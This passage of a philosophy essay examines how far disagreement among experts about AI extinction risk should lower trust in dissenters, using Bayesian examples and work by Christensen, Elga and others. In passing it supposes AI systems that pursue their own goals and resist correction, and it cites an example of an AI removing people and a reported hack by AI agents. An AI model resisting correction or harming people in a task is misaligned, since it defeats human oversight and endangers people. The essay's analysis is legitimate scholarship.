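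He adds that this is no insult to Vanna's intelligence. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the concept that "simultaneous" expressed, and saying so doesn't imply that Einstein was confused. Williamson replies in *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020) that a novice learning mathematics gradually stops being tempted to make a certain kind of mistake, so a temptation can fade while understanding remains or even improves. It is less clear that the same could happen with an inference as basic as Vanna's.

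Whoever is right about Vanna, Boghossian's view gives little help to someone who wants to dismiss a dissenter about AI. He accepts that an expert can fully understand even an elementary rule of logic and reject it for theoretical reasons, as long as she still feels drawn to accept it. Many sceptics would admit that Hinton's carbon dioxide example is worrying at first sight, and explain why they think it is mistaken.

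Boghossian also offers a better way to criticise a dissenter. Suppose someone sees a fox in New York but mistakenly believes that the city has no foxes, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. He has good evidence of a fox but ignores it because of that belief. A dissenter could likewise fully understand a claim, have good reason to accept it, and reject it because of a mistaken theory. But a critic who says this about LeCun has to identify the belief that is misleading him and show that it is false, which requires an argument about AI.

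The debate between Boghossian and Williamson is a good example of informed dissent. Their joint book runs to 18 chapters, according to the philosopher Crispin Wright's overview, *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023). At one point Boghossian thinks Williamson has misunderstood his argument. He writes, "Let me see if I can explain myself better", and goes through it again.

### Understanding a religion from outside

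Theologians argued about a similar question long before philosophers of language did. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury wrote that he believed in order to understand. If only believers can understand a religion, no unbeliever is competent to reject it. An unbeliever could likewise claim that anyone who understood where religious belief comes from would give it up.

MacIntyre (1964), in *Is understanding religion compatible with believing?*, argues that believers and sceptics have to understand each other even to disagree, but that if two people disagreed in every judgement that used a certain concept, it would be hard to say they shared the concept. He infers that people can't share concepts unless they share judgements "at least to some degree". Wikforss (2009), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, takes a similar position about language in general. She thinks that understanding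 requires assent, but that the requirement applies to a speaker's judgements taken together rather than to one sentence at a time.

The most plausible version of the view seems to be that people must share some beliefs about a subject to understand each other's claims about it. The famous disputants about AI easily meet this requirement. Hinton and LeCun agree about what a neural network is and how engineers train one, even though they disagree about the risk of extinction. If they also disagreed about everything to do with neural networks and training, we might wonder whether they were talking about the same thing.

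In *Wittgensteinian Fideism*, Kai Nielsen accepts that an outsider needs something like a participant's grasp of a religion to understand it deeply, just as an anthropologist needs to know a tribe's way of life from the inside. But he thinks someone can understand a religion this way and still reject it. Likewise, a sceptic who spent a year working with AI safety researchers might understand their concerns much better and still not share them.

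### From logic to forecasts

The examples from logic are about understanding words and sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately from understanding the natural world and other people. One could object that AI risk calls for understanding the world. If that means seeing why AI is dangerous, it does require accepting that AI is dangerous, but only because it requires the danger to be real, so it can't be used to support the claim that the danger is real. If it means knowing the arguments or being able to do new work, people who reject the claim can have it too.

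A forecast also leaves far more room for informed dissent than a rule of logic does. Consider one route to catastrophe:

1. Developers build systems more capable than people.
2. Those systems pursue goals of their own.
3. The goals conflict with what people want.
4. The systems resist correction.
5. People fail to stop them.

Suppose two researchers understand every step equally well. One thinks each step has a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones do, and the other puts each at 50%. The first gets 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for all five steps, and the second gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Neither number is a good estimate of the total risk, since a catastrophe could also happen in other ways. But the first estimate is almost twenty times the second, even though neither researcher has misunderstood any step. If McGee could understand "if" and reject modus ponens, a researcher can certainly understand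 this forecast and think step 4 is unlikely.

Some denials do show that a person has misunderstood a claim. A man who says that AI can't threaten us because computers can't feel hatred is answering a claim that Hinton didn't make, since the system in Hinton's example gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide. A woman who says that Marcus must be wrong about extinction because AI is already doing harm has misunderstood him too, since he agrees about the harm. Their reasons reveal the mistake. If either had only said "no", it would have been much harder to tell, and the natural next step would have been to ask what they thought the claim was. The man may also have a better reason that he hasn't mentioned, and someone could find out by pointing out that Hinton's example doesn't involve hatred and seeing how he responds.

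## How much a dissenting opinion should lower one's estimate of the dissenter

When someone rejects a claim without giving a reason, the rejection is still some evidence about that person. If you are fairly sure that a bridge is safe and an engineer tells you it isn't, you may start to doubt both the bridge and the engineer. You can work out how much to doubt each with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising beliefs on new evidence.

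### One dissenter

Suppose Ruth has read about AI risk and is 90% confident that a claim, C, is true. Hugo is a researcher she knows only by reputation, and before hearing his view, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he is competent on this question. He has a 90% chance of getting it right if he is competent and a 50% chance if he isn't. She assumes that his competence doesn't depend on whether C is true. Hugo then tells her that C is false.

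Out of 1,000 situations like this one, C would be true in 900. Hugo would be competent in 720 of those, wrongly denying C in 72, and guessing in the other 180, denying C in 90. C would be false in the remaining 100 situations. Hugo would be competent in 80 of those, correctly denying C in 72, and guessing in the other 20, denying C in 10.

| Cases in which Hugo denies C | Hugo is competent | Hugo is guessing | Total |
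|---|---|---|---|
| C is true | 72 | 90 | 162 |
| C is false | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Total | 144 | 100 | 244 |

Hugo is competent in 144 of the 244 cases, so Ruth's estimate of his competence should fall from 80% to 59%. C is true in 162 of them, so she should also move a long way towards his opinion, lowering her confidence in C from 90% to 66%.

She doesn't know whether he is competent. If he is, his denial exactly offsets her own confidence, and the probability of C falls to 50%. If he is guessing, his answer is no evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 90%. Her estimate should therefore be an average of the two, weighted by how much she trusts him after hearing his answer, as *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows for a more general case. Here that average is 0.59 × 50% + 0.41 × 90%, or 66%.

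Ruth should also still think that Hugo is probably competent. His answer would justify thinking he probably isn't only if she had started out more than 97% confident in C. Even if she had been certain of C, she should still give him a 44% chance of being competent, because competent people get this sort of question wrong one time in ten.

Some philosophers would say that Ruth shouldn't use her own view of C to judge Hugo at all. Even if she may, it justifies lowering her estimate of him by much less than a circular dismissal requires.

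### Ignoring him, or counting his answer twice

If Ruth decided that Hugo's answer shows he doesn't understand the problem and stayed at 90%, she would be treating him as if he were certainly guessing, even though he is probably competent.

She would also be breaking a basic rule of probability, which is that her confidence after hearing Hugo's answer should, on average, equal the 90% she started with. There is about a 76% chance that he will agree with her, and if he does, her confidence should rise to 98%. If she lets disagreement lower it to 66%, the average stays at 90%. If she ignores disagreement instead, her confidence will end up at either 98% or 90%, and on average at about 96%, so she can expect to become more confident just by asking him.

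Ruth can also make a subtler mistake that looks like caution. After correctly lowering her estimate that Hugo is competent to 59%, she uses that figure to decide how much weight his answer deserves. Starting again from 90% confidence in her own answer, she ends at 76% instead of 66%. This counts Hugo's answer twice, because she had already used it to lower her estimate of his competence.

If she keeps going, the next round lowers her probability that he is competent to 34% and raises her confidence in C to 84%. The round after that gives 16% and 87%. Eventually he seems certain to be incompetent, and her confidence in C is back at 90%. Someone who repeats this mistake often enough ends up ignoring the dissenter completely, although each round looks like a sensible adjustment.

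In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) describe a mistake they call "pre-screening", in which people first use an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then use the same statements to form their beliefs. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this is why people who disagree about climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts to trust, and why first impressions of an expert can have lasting effects. In their model, such disagreements arise even when everyone starts with the same beliefs and receives the same information.

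However, distrusting experts who disagree with you doesn't prove that you have made this mistake. Ruth can lower her opinion of Hugo without making it if she uses her original 80% to weigh his answer about C, and uses the 59% only when he next gives an opinion on an unrelated question.

### What the listener already believes

If Ruth had started with 50% confidence in C, Hugo's denial should have left her estimate of his competence at 80%, because she would have thought him equally likely to say yes or no whether he was competent or guessing. Her confidence in C should have dropped to 18%, because she would have had no strong view of her own to set against his. If she had started at 10%, his denial should have *raised* her estimate of his competence to 87%.

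An undecided person can't learn which of Hinton and LeCun is the better judge by hearing their conclusions. Someone with a firm opinion can learn a little, but only if that opinion is well founded.

People do judge experts partly by whether they agree with them. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes how people's views of a source and its message influence each other. The UCI School of Social Ecology reports a study in which people rated their trust in experts whose credentials and views on abortion varied. Agreement with the expert mattered more than twice as much as credentials. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their views as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know.

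It can be rational to lower one's estimate of a person's competence somewhat because they disagree. Suppose Ruth gives a doctor an 80% chance of being competent on a medical question and an engineer 50%. She is 90% confident of the answer, the doctor disagrees with her and the engineer agrees. She should now put the doctor at 59% and the engineer at 62%. This result depends on her 90% confidence being justified and on the question having a right answer. Abortion is a poor example of such a question because much of the disagreement is moral, and an expert's moral views may be weak evidence of whether she can read a medical study.

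A dissenting opinion should lower one's estimate of the dissenter much less when the dissenter has a good track record. Suppose Ruth had checked Hugo's answers to ten earlier questions of the same kind and found that nine were right. She would then be about 99% sure of his competence before he spoke about C. His denial of C would lower this only to 98%, and would lower her confidence in C to 51%. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so people's opinions of each other's competence depend unusually heavily on their opinions about C.

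### Theories about why the other side is wrong

So far we have assumed that an incompetent Hugo is equally likely to affirm or deny C, but real mistakes usually lean one way. Suppose Ruth thinks AI is dangerous and believes that people who don't understand the subject deny this 90% of the time, whatever the truth, because they assume that machines will remain tools. Hugo's denial is then what she would expect from an incompetent person. If she instead believes that such people tend to fear AI because of films about killer robots, his denial would suggest that he knows something about the subject.

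| How often an incompetent person would deny C | Hugo's competence after he denies C | Ruth's confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 90% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 42% | 73% |

When someone who believes a claim C about AI risk meets a person who denies it, her estimate of his competence can halve or rise, depending on her theory of why people get C wrong. She therefore needs evidence for that theory, and the evidence can't be that people who deny C are wrong, because that assumes C. She could look at what people say before they have learned anything about AI, or at whether their answers change as they learn more. A sceptic who blames fear of AI on films would need the same kind of evidence.

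The last row of the table also covers people with a motive. Noor and Yang describe a sender who gives the same report whatever the truth, to persuade anyone who takes it at face value. A company's spokesman, for example, might insist that its products are safe whether or not they are. Even if Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that Hugo is like this, she can't stay at 90%. She could do that only if she were sure that he was like this, or sure that he was guessing.

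His denial might even make her *more* confident in C. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought something like this could happen. In a textbook passage reproduced in the blog post *Converging and Diverging Views* (2009), he points out that we usually learn only that a colleague has *claimed* an experiment gave a certain result. If we think deception is more likely than the claim, he writes, hearing the claim can have the opposite effect from the one the claimant intended. A commenter on the post objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, since being caught in a lie would hurt them.

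The commenter is right about most untrustworthy people. Someone who guesses, or who always says the same thing, gives Ruth no reason to lower her confidence in what he says. Jaynes's reversal requires a source who is wrong more often than chance. If an incompetent Hugo always gave the wrong answer, his denial could increase Ruth's confidence in C only if she already thought it at least 44% likely that he was incompetent. Anyone that reliably wrong about AI risk would probably have to know the truth and hide it, or make some mistake that reversed his conclusions.

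### Different reactions to the same news

Jaynes's larger purpose was to explain how reasonable people can hear the same news and come to disagree. In his example, retold in XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, a Mr N goes on television to claim that a commonly used drug is unsafe. Suppose two viewers are both 90% sure that the drug is safe. One thinks there is an 80% chance that Mr N is competent and, like Ruth, drops to 66%. The other thinks there is only a 5% chance and drops to 89%. They now disagree, although neither has made a mistake. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to argue that different initial trust in sources can be enough to make people's beliefs diverge, even if their opinions on the question don't affect how they treat the evidence.

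People can also react differently when the facts are not in doubt. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) discuss an experiment by Scott Plous in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that had put American forces on heightened readiness for three minutes before officials realised the mistake. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Benoît and Dubra suggest an explanation other than bias. People who think backup safeguards matter most would already tend to favour deterrence and would be reassured that the safeguards worked, while people who think the main system matters most would already tend to oppose deterrence and would be alarmed by the malfunction. They predict that well-informed experts who disagree will be especially prone to move further apart in this way.

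The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which LeCun blames on badly designed tests, resembles the false alarm. If Ruth learned that LeCun was still as confident as ever after the hack, she shouldn't automatically count this as independent evidence that he reasons badly. His confidence may follow from what he already believed about the importance of good engineering, and she could argue with him about that belief.

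### More than one dissenter

Suppose a second researcher, whom Ruth also considers 80% likely to be competent, denies C as well. If the two researchers' competence is independent, her confidence in C should fall to about 30%. Her estimate that Hugo is competent should recover from 59% to 75%, because it now looks more likely that he was right.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people reason like this. They used a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which resembles Ruth's except that a reliable source is never wrong. When a source reported something unlikely, participants at first thought it less reliable. Further reports of the same thing restored their trust, but less if they learned that the sources belonged to one school of thought.

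If Hugo and his colleague were trained together, so that either both are competent or neither is, Ruth's confidence should fall only to 43%, and her estimate of the probability that Hugo is competent should stay at 59%. If the colleague is just repeating what Hugo told him, Ruth has learned nothing new, and her confidence should stay at 66%.

The assumption of independence becomes absurd with larger numbers. Of the 100 specialists, 60 accept C and 40 reject it. If each were an independent source as good as Hugo, someone who started undecided should conclude that the odds in favour of C were more than ten trillion to one. A 60–40 split doesn't justify that much confidence. About 82 of 100 such sources should have given the right answer, so a split this close is a sign that many of the specialists share a mistake or that the question is harder than Ruth assumed.

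People on either side of the AI dispute can share a mistake because they read the same papers, work at the same few companies and have friends in common. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship programme, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among the same number of independent researchers. The same is true of sceptics who all learned from the same professor. But a shared background only reduces the weight of the extra opinions, and Ruth can't use it to dismiss the dissenters while counting everyone who agrees with her separately. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) mentions models of communities in which people give less weight to evidence from those who disagree, and which can remain polarised for a long time.

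### Circle-squarers

Mathematicians sometimes dismiss people because of their conclusion alone. The ancient problem of squaring the circle is to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Amateurs kept announcing solutions, and a mathematician who receives one can reject it without looking for the mistake.

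This works because a mathematician can be practically certain that the construction is impossible, since anyone with the training can check the proof and generations of students have done so. It works equally because competent people who have studied the question almost never get it wrong. Suppose a competent person would claim to have squared the circle only once in 10,000 times, and an incompetent person half the time. Then someone the mathematician had thought 80% likely to be competent now has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being so. Hugo still had a 44% chance of being competent, even given complete certainty about C, because competent people were wrong one time in ten.

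Noor and Yang give an everyday example of how an unusual message can discredit its source. If a relative texts you asking for money, as relatives fairly often do, you worry that he is in trouble. If a mere acquaintance sends the same text, you suspect a scam. In their figures, both people are twice as likely to ask when they need money as when they don't, but the acquaintance hardly ever asks. If you thought there was a 1% chance that any text was from a scammer, who would certainly ask, and even odds that the sender was in need, you should be about 98% sure that your relative's text is genuine, but less than 2% sure that your acquaintance's is.

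We can dismiss the circle-squarer without circular reasoning because the proof against him doesn't depend on whether he accepts it. He can read it himself, and if he insists that his construction works, someone can find the faulty step. A long record of failures can also partly justify dismissal. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle in 1775, after decades of bad ones and more than a century before Lindemann's proof. The dismissal applies only to the claim about the circle. Thomas Hobbes was convinced that he had squared it, and people still have good reason to read him on politics.

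Neither side of the AI dispute has a proof like Lindemann's. The case for concern and LeCun's case against it both rest on predictions, and informed people can give those predictions very different odds. Nor can anyone point to a long list of failed attempts to deny C, because there has been no way to check such attempts.

It also seems unlikely that competent people are nearly always right about this question. The three Turing laureates are divided, so at least one of them must be wrong. Someone could reply that whoever is wrong was never competent to judge the risk, but they would need a reason other than his answer. Three people are too few to give a reliable error rate. But if competent people get the question right only two times in three, Hugo's denial should lower Ruth's estimate that he is competent from 80% to just 75%, and her confidence in C from 90% to 84%. On a question this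 hard, disagreement is weak evidence that someone is incompetent, and it is also weaker evidence that Ruth is wrong than it would be on an easier question.

Some narrower claims are much better established. Someone who denied that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, for example, would deserve to lose credibility as a commentator on AI. LeCun accepts that the hack happened, but a critic could fairly hold his view of extinction against him if she showed that it depended on denying something as well established as that.

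## Judging a dissenter without using the disputed reasoning

When Hugo denied C, Ruth used her own confidence in C to lower her estimate of his competence. The philosopher David Christensen thinks people generally shouldn't judge dissenters this way. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he defends the independence principle, under which you must assess someone's reliability on a question without relying on the reasoning that led to your own answer when deciding how far their disagreement should change your mind.

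Without a rule like this, someone who believed C could argue that C is true, so anyone who rejects it is wrong and can be ignored, however reliable they are on other questions. A complete beginner could use the same argument to dismiss many people he himself considered experts.

### What you may still use

Ana thinks each diner owes $45, and Ben thinks each owes $43. Ana can't dismiss Ben's answer on the ground that the correct one is $45. She also can't argue that he must have made a mistake because the bill with the tip is $180 and four shares of $43 make only $172. That argument doesn't use her answer, but it relies on a step that led her to it. If Ben has already agreed that the bill with the tip is $180, Christensen would probably let her use that step, since he suggests setting aside only the disputed reasoning.

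She can always use facts *about* her reasoning, such as how tired she was. In a later paper, *Formulating Independence*, Christensen adds the example of a friend who is known to be bad at sums when the bill has sevens in it. If tonight's bill has three sevens, that is a fair reason to trust the friend's answer less.

Ruth's calculation might be acceptable too. If her 90% came from a record of being right on nine out of ten such questions, it reflected her reliability, and she could have reached the same figures without considering C. But if it came from her arguments for C, she used the disputed reasoning to judge Hugo. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so a figure like hers nearly always comes from the arguments.

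Some cases look like counterexamples. Suppose Ana worked out the bill on paper, checked it repeatedly with a calculator, and got $45 every time. Ben says he did the same and got $43. Most people think Ana can stay almost as confident as before, although her only reason to doubt Ben seems to be his answer. Christensen replies that she has another reason. Two people who had both checked so carefully would hardly ever disagree, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or not paying attention. Ana can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for Ben. She could have worked out this reasoning before the bill arrived, so it doesn't depend on $45 being right.

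*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) treats absurd answers in a similar way. Before dinner, Ana would have expected that if Ben gave an answer she found crazy, such as $450, he would be the one who was wrong. But if she learns that Ben finds her answer equally crazy, and that in past disputes like this each of them has been wrong about half the time, she has no advantage over him. The two sides of the AI dispute find each other's estimates absurd, so a person's incredulity gives her little reason to trust her own side more.

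A long series of disagreements can also count against someone. Christensen imagines that everyone owns a different almanac. 99% of the almanacs are right 98% of the time. The rest come from a publisher that does no research and are right only 1% of the time. You have excellent reason to think that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one true-or-false question, and the two books' mistakes are independent, the chance that yours is right falls from 98% to about 60%. If they contradict each other on 17 unrelated questions, the stranger's almanac is almost certainly a bad one, and you can be more than 99.9% sure of your almanac's answer to the first question.

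Counting disagreements separately works only if the questions are unrelated. Two AI researchers might disagree about how fast AI systems will improve, whether the systems will resist correction, and whether tests can reveal the systems' goals. If all three disagreements come from one difference of opinion about how machines learn, they should count as closer to one disagreement than three.

Scientists in some fields suspect dissenters more readily than scientists in others. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. The climate scientists were more inclined than the astrophysicists to doubt that experts who rejected their field's dominant views were as well informed as other experts. Beebe and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising when so many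 ideological pundits pose as climate experts. A climate scientist can often recognise these pundits by their lack of training, so her suspicion can have a basis independent of the disputed reasoning. Beebe and colleagues also think that gaps in the data may make the astrophysicists more tolerant. The data on AI catastrophe have gaps more like those in cosmic-ray research than those in climate science.

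### Does the principle throw away evidence?

Although Thomas Kelly is a leading critic of the independence principle, he acknowledged (2006) that on many controversial questions he couldn't discount everyone who disagreed with him as unintelligent, thoughtless or ignorant of the data. Christensen discusses Kelly's example of two people, Right and Wrong, who consider each other peers. Their shared evidence supports 20% confidence in a claim, but Right arrives at 20% and Wrong at 80%. If each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own, both end up at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far when only one made a mistake. He complains that facts about what people believe have swamped the original evidence.

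Kelly's second example is worse for the view he is attacking. Two people look at the same evidence and arrive at 70% and 90%. The view implies that they become reasonable by compromising on 80%, even though the evidence supports only 20%.

Christensen replies that the principle covers only how to respond to the disagreement, which is one piece of evidence. A person can respond to it correctly and still be unreasonable because he misjudged the rest. Wrong should have moved to 20% before he met anyone. Right made no such mistake, and her move to 50% was a sensible response to misleading evidence. If the case for concern about AI is as strong as its supporters think, a sceptic who merely splits the difference with them is still too confident that AI is safe.

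Christensen also argues that Kelly's alternative, weighing the original reasons together with the disagreement, doesn't work for the restaurant bill. Given the total and the tip, it is mathematically certain that each diner owes $45. If Ana gave that reasoning full weight, a hundred calculating prodigies who all got $43 couldn't make her less confident, but almost everyone thinks they should. So she has to set her reasoning aside, at least partly, to take seriously the possibility that she made a mistake. This supports the principle in arithmetic, and Christensen thinks the same holds for less certain kinds of reasoning.

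The principle has more trouble with plainly unreasonable dissenters. Kelly later gave the example of a Holocaust denier. It seems fair to think badly of the denier's judgement because the evidence that the Holocaust happened is overwhelming, but the principle would have you set that evidence aside. Christensen's own example is a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. He disputes nearly everything you believe, including that you are sane. Once you set all that aside, you have nothing left to show that you are more reliable than he is.

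Christensen distinguishes two rules for what to do after the independent assessment, and he prefers the lenient one. Under the strict rule, you must move towards a dissenter unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable, so the man in the foil hat could force you to give up almost all your beliefs. Under the lenient rule, you must move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the dissenter is about as reliable as you are. You have hardly any such reason with the man in the foil hat, so you can keep your beliefs more or less as they are.

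### May the disputed mistake count a little?

David Enoch takes a middle position in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010). He argues that you can't treat yourself as just one more instrument to compare with others, because you have to use your own beliefs to assess any instrument. If you believe a claim for good reasons and a peer denies it, you may count the peer's apparent mistake as some evidence that they are less reliable than you thought. Your reason is that the claim is true, not that you believe it. Enoch still thinks you should often become less confident in the claim, so his view doesn't justify ignoring the peer.

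Elga argues against favouring your own side even this much. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch a series of horse races, disagree about who won 100 of them, and never learn the results. If you could be 70% confident in your own verdict each time, you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and she had been right about 30. Merely comparing your answers with hers would then give you excellent evidence that you were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, and for horse races it plainly is. It is less obviously absurd when someone can give reasons for each verdict, but both sides of the AI dispute can give reasons.

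Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks the principle that you must judge a dissenter without using the disputed reasoning is false. Suppose you have moved into a flat where someone called Adams used to live, and her post keeps arriving. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate live there, which seems a perfectly good reason to discount Priscilla's opinion. But it is also your reason for disagreeing with her, so the principle would stop you from using it. A defender could reply that you may still mention that you have more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having the evidence but not say what it is.

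Lord then tries limiting the principle to people with the same evidence. But if a philosophy professor and a student read the same passage and disagree about its conclusion, Lord thinks the professor can fairly point to the sentences that show the student is wrong. That leaves a version that applies only to epistemic peers. It has no uncontroversial counterexamples, but it has lost much of its original appeal, because people can also be dogmatic towards those who aren't their peers. The student, for example, would be dogmatic if he said the professor must be wrong because he himself disagreed. Lord thinks even the peer version fails. If your roommate had all the same evidence as you and believed that Adams still lived in the flat, you could cite that evidence against him.

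*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (Moon 2016) offers more counterexamples and a revised principle. In one counterexample, retold by Christensen, a reliable friend tells Boris that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris can apparently dismiss Quinn, but only by relying on the claim Quinn disputes. Christensen replies that Boris can instead rely on the kind of evidence he has. A source he knew to be reliable made a claim and warned him about someone who might deny it, and in such cases the claim is usually true.

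The same reply seems to work for Priscilla. You can say, without assuming that Adams has left, that people who live in a small flat are hardly ever wrong about who else lives there, while people who sort mail sometimes are. Similarly, a safety researcher can point out that she has read a laboratory's test results and her critic hasn't. She can also show him the results, which is usually the best way to persuade him. But she can't treat her interpretation of them as proof that he is incompetent to interpret them.

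Lord allows that conciliation might be right even if nobody can derive it from an independence principle. *More hope for conciliationism* argues that conciliation probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect our first-order beliefs at all.

### Ann and Beth

Elga thinks that conciliation needn't leave people without firm opinions on contested questions, because they have fewer peers on such questions than they suppose.

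His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on abortion, however clever and well informed she is.

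One could object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too, and that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions as one big disagreement. Elga replies that once she does, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's reliability. By comparison, you can say what you think of the singer Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what you have read in the tabloids, but not if you set aside the existence of the Earth, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it.

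Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and a fine judge of films. But Ann's view of whether those abilities make someone a good judge of ethics depends on her own ethical views. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't have to treat Beth as a peer on the ethical questions they disagree about, and so doesn't have to suspend judgement.

Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing left to judge Beth by, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments. He also thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually, because the more two people disagree about, the less they have left to judge each other by. Elga accepts that Ann would have to give Beth's opinion significant weight if they disagreed only about abortion and a few related questions, and he thinks most people defer to others much less than they should.

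Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, agrees that deep disagreements give people little reason to treat each other as peers. Disagreeing about abortion with a friend who shares all your other moral views should worry you much more than disagreeing with a homicidal sociopath who rejects every moral belief you have. But Vavova adds a qualification that is easy to miss in Elga's account. If Ann has no independent reason to think Beth is as reliable as she is, she has no independent reason to think Beth is less reliable either. Ann doesn't have to treat Beth as a peer, but she can't claim on this basis that Beth is her inferior.

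### How tangled is the AI dispute?

People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about how quickly AI will progress, how much a theoretical argument is worth before anyone has built the system it describes, and whether a machine trained to do one thing might come to pursue another. Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, describes deep disagreements as ones in which every attempt at a resolution reveals new points of disagreement. The argument about the hack of Hugging Face followed this pattern, because people who accepted the same facts still disagreed about what those facts suggested.

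People who disagree about AI risk even disagree about what makes someone a good judge of it. Yampolskiy, Jordan and Ball, for example, give conflicting rules. This is much like Ann's problem with Beth's mathematics. Jordan could grant that a safety researcher has read everything on instrumental convergence and still deny that this reading makes anyone better at predicting what machines will do.

But the AI dispute is less tangled than Elga's version of the abortion dispute. Hinton and LeCun could both recognise someone who didn't know how neural networks work, and the specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. Much of the dispute is also about facts that people will be able to check. For example, both sides can check whether a 2024 prediction about what AI would be able to do by 2026 was right. Experiments can show whether a particular system resists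 correction, though not what all future systems will do.

People on opposite sides can often judge each other's skill at forecasting progress or reading an experiment, but they find it much harder to agree on how far either skill carries over to predicting extinction. They have more independent grounds for judging each other than Ann and Beth do, but far fewer than two diners with a calculator.

Even good independent grounds are hard to use fairly. Christensen describes Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is sure he is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that many of his compatriots disagree and that his loathing may distort his judgement, so he tries to assess their reliability without relying on his opinion of the president. But he wants to believe that they are bigots or victims of manipulation, so his loathing may distort this assessment too. In the same way, a researcher who fears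 for her children's lives could easily underrate sceptics about AI risk, and an engineer who has spent his career building AI systems could easily underrate people who want to stop them.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen describes a more general version of the problem in "cognitive islands", which are subjects where only experts can recognise experts. People seeking advice on these subjects have to choose advisers using the same judgement they want the advisers to improve. Nguyen thinks they can fall into a "runaway echo chamber", in which poor judgement leads them to poor advisers, who make their judgement worse. He doesn't conclude that they can never find a good adviser.

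Suppose that Leo knows nothing about AI risk but has a hunch that practical experience matters most, so he reads engineers who have built commercial systems. They tell him that theoretical arguments about superintelligence are worthless, which makes him surer that he was right to choose engineers. When he later comes across a theorist with a strong argument, he doesn't consider it. His sister Maya starts with a hunch that careful argument matters most, so she reads the theorists, who tell her that engineers don't think about the long term. After a year, each of them knows a great deal about AI and thinks the other has been listening to fools. At least one of them has been badly misled, even though both did the reading and listened to the advisers they trusted.

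More evidence might not bring the two sides together, since reasonable people can move further apart after hearing the same news. Freeborn and colleagues discuss a model in which this can happen because people's beliefs about a question are linked to their beliefs about whom to trust. They illustrate this with polls from 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate about her accusation against him. After the testimony, the share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, while belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%.

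Cognitive islands are the strongest reason to think that some circularity is unavoidable. However carefully Leo chooses his advisers, he has to use standards he already holds. Christensen similarly says that anyone trying to assess their own reliability has only their own beliefs to do it with.

But relying on your own standards is different from a circular dismissal. Leo could decide what makes a good adviser before he knows what any candidate thinks about extinction. His standards might still be bad, but an engineer who was worried about AI could meet them, and would then be evidence against what Leo expected. If he counted only unworried engineers as real engineers, no engineer could ever provide such evidence. He could also check which advisers had been right about smaller questions that have since been settled, which would give him some evidence about their judgment on AI risk without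 relying on the disputed reasoning.

### When no independent ground remains

If two people set aside everything they dispute and have nothing left with which to judge each other, neither has grounds to dismiss the other. Vavova explains why by comparing the situation to disagreeing about a leaking office ceiling with someone you know only to be human. You think an ice jam caused the leak. The other person might be a Californian who has never seen snow, or might come from Wisconsin and know far more about ice than you do. You can't tell, so you have no basis for calling them incompetent.

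Others think that both people should suspend judgement. Nathan King, whose argument Vavova discusses, asks how a belief can be rational if you have no view on whether you are more likely to be right than the person who rejects it. This natural worry leads back to the strict rule, under which a stranger who disputed everything could oblige you to believe nothing. Kieran Setiya raises a different difficulty. If there is no fact about how reliable you should think the other person is, there may be no fact about how confident you should be in the disputed claim. Vavova answers that disagreement is only one kind of evidence, and that when it gives no clear guidance, you still have the other evidence about the claim.

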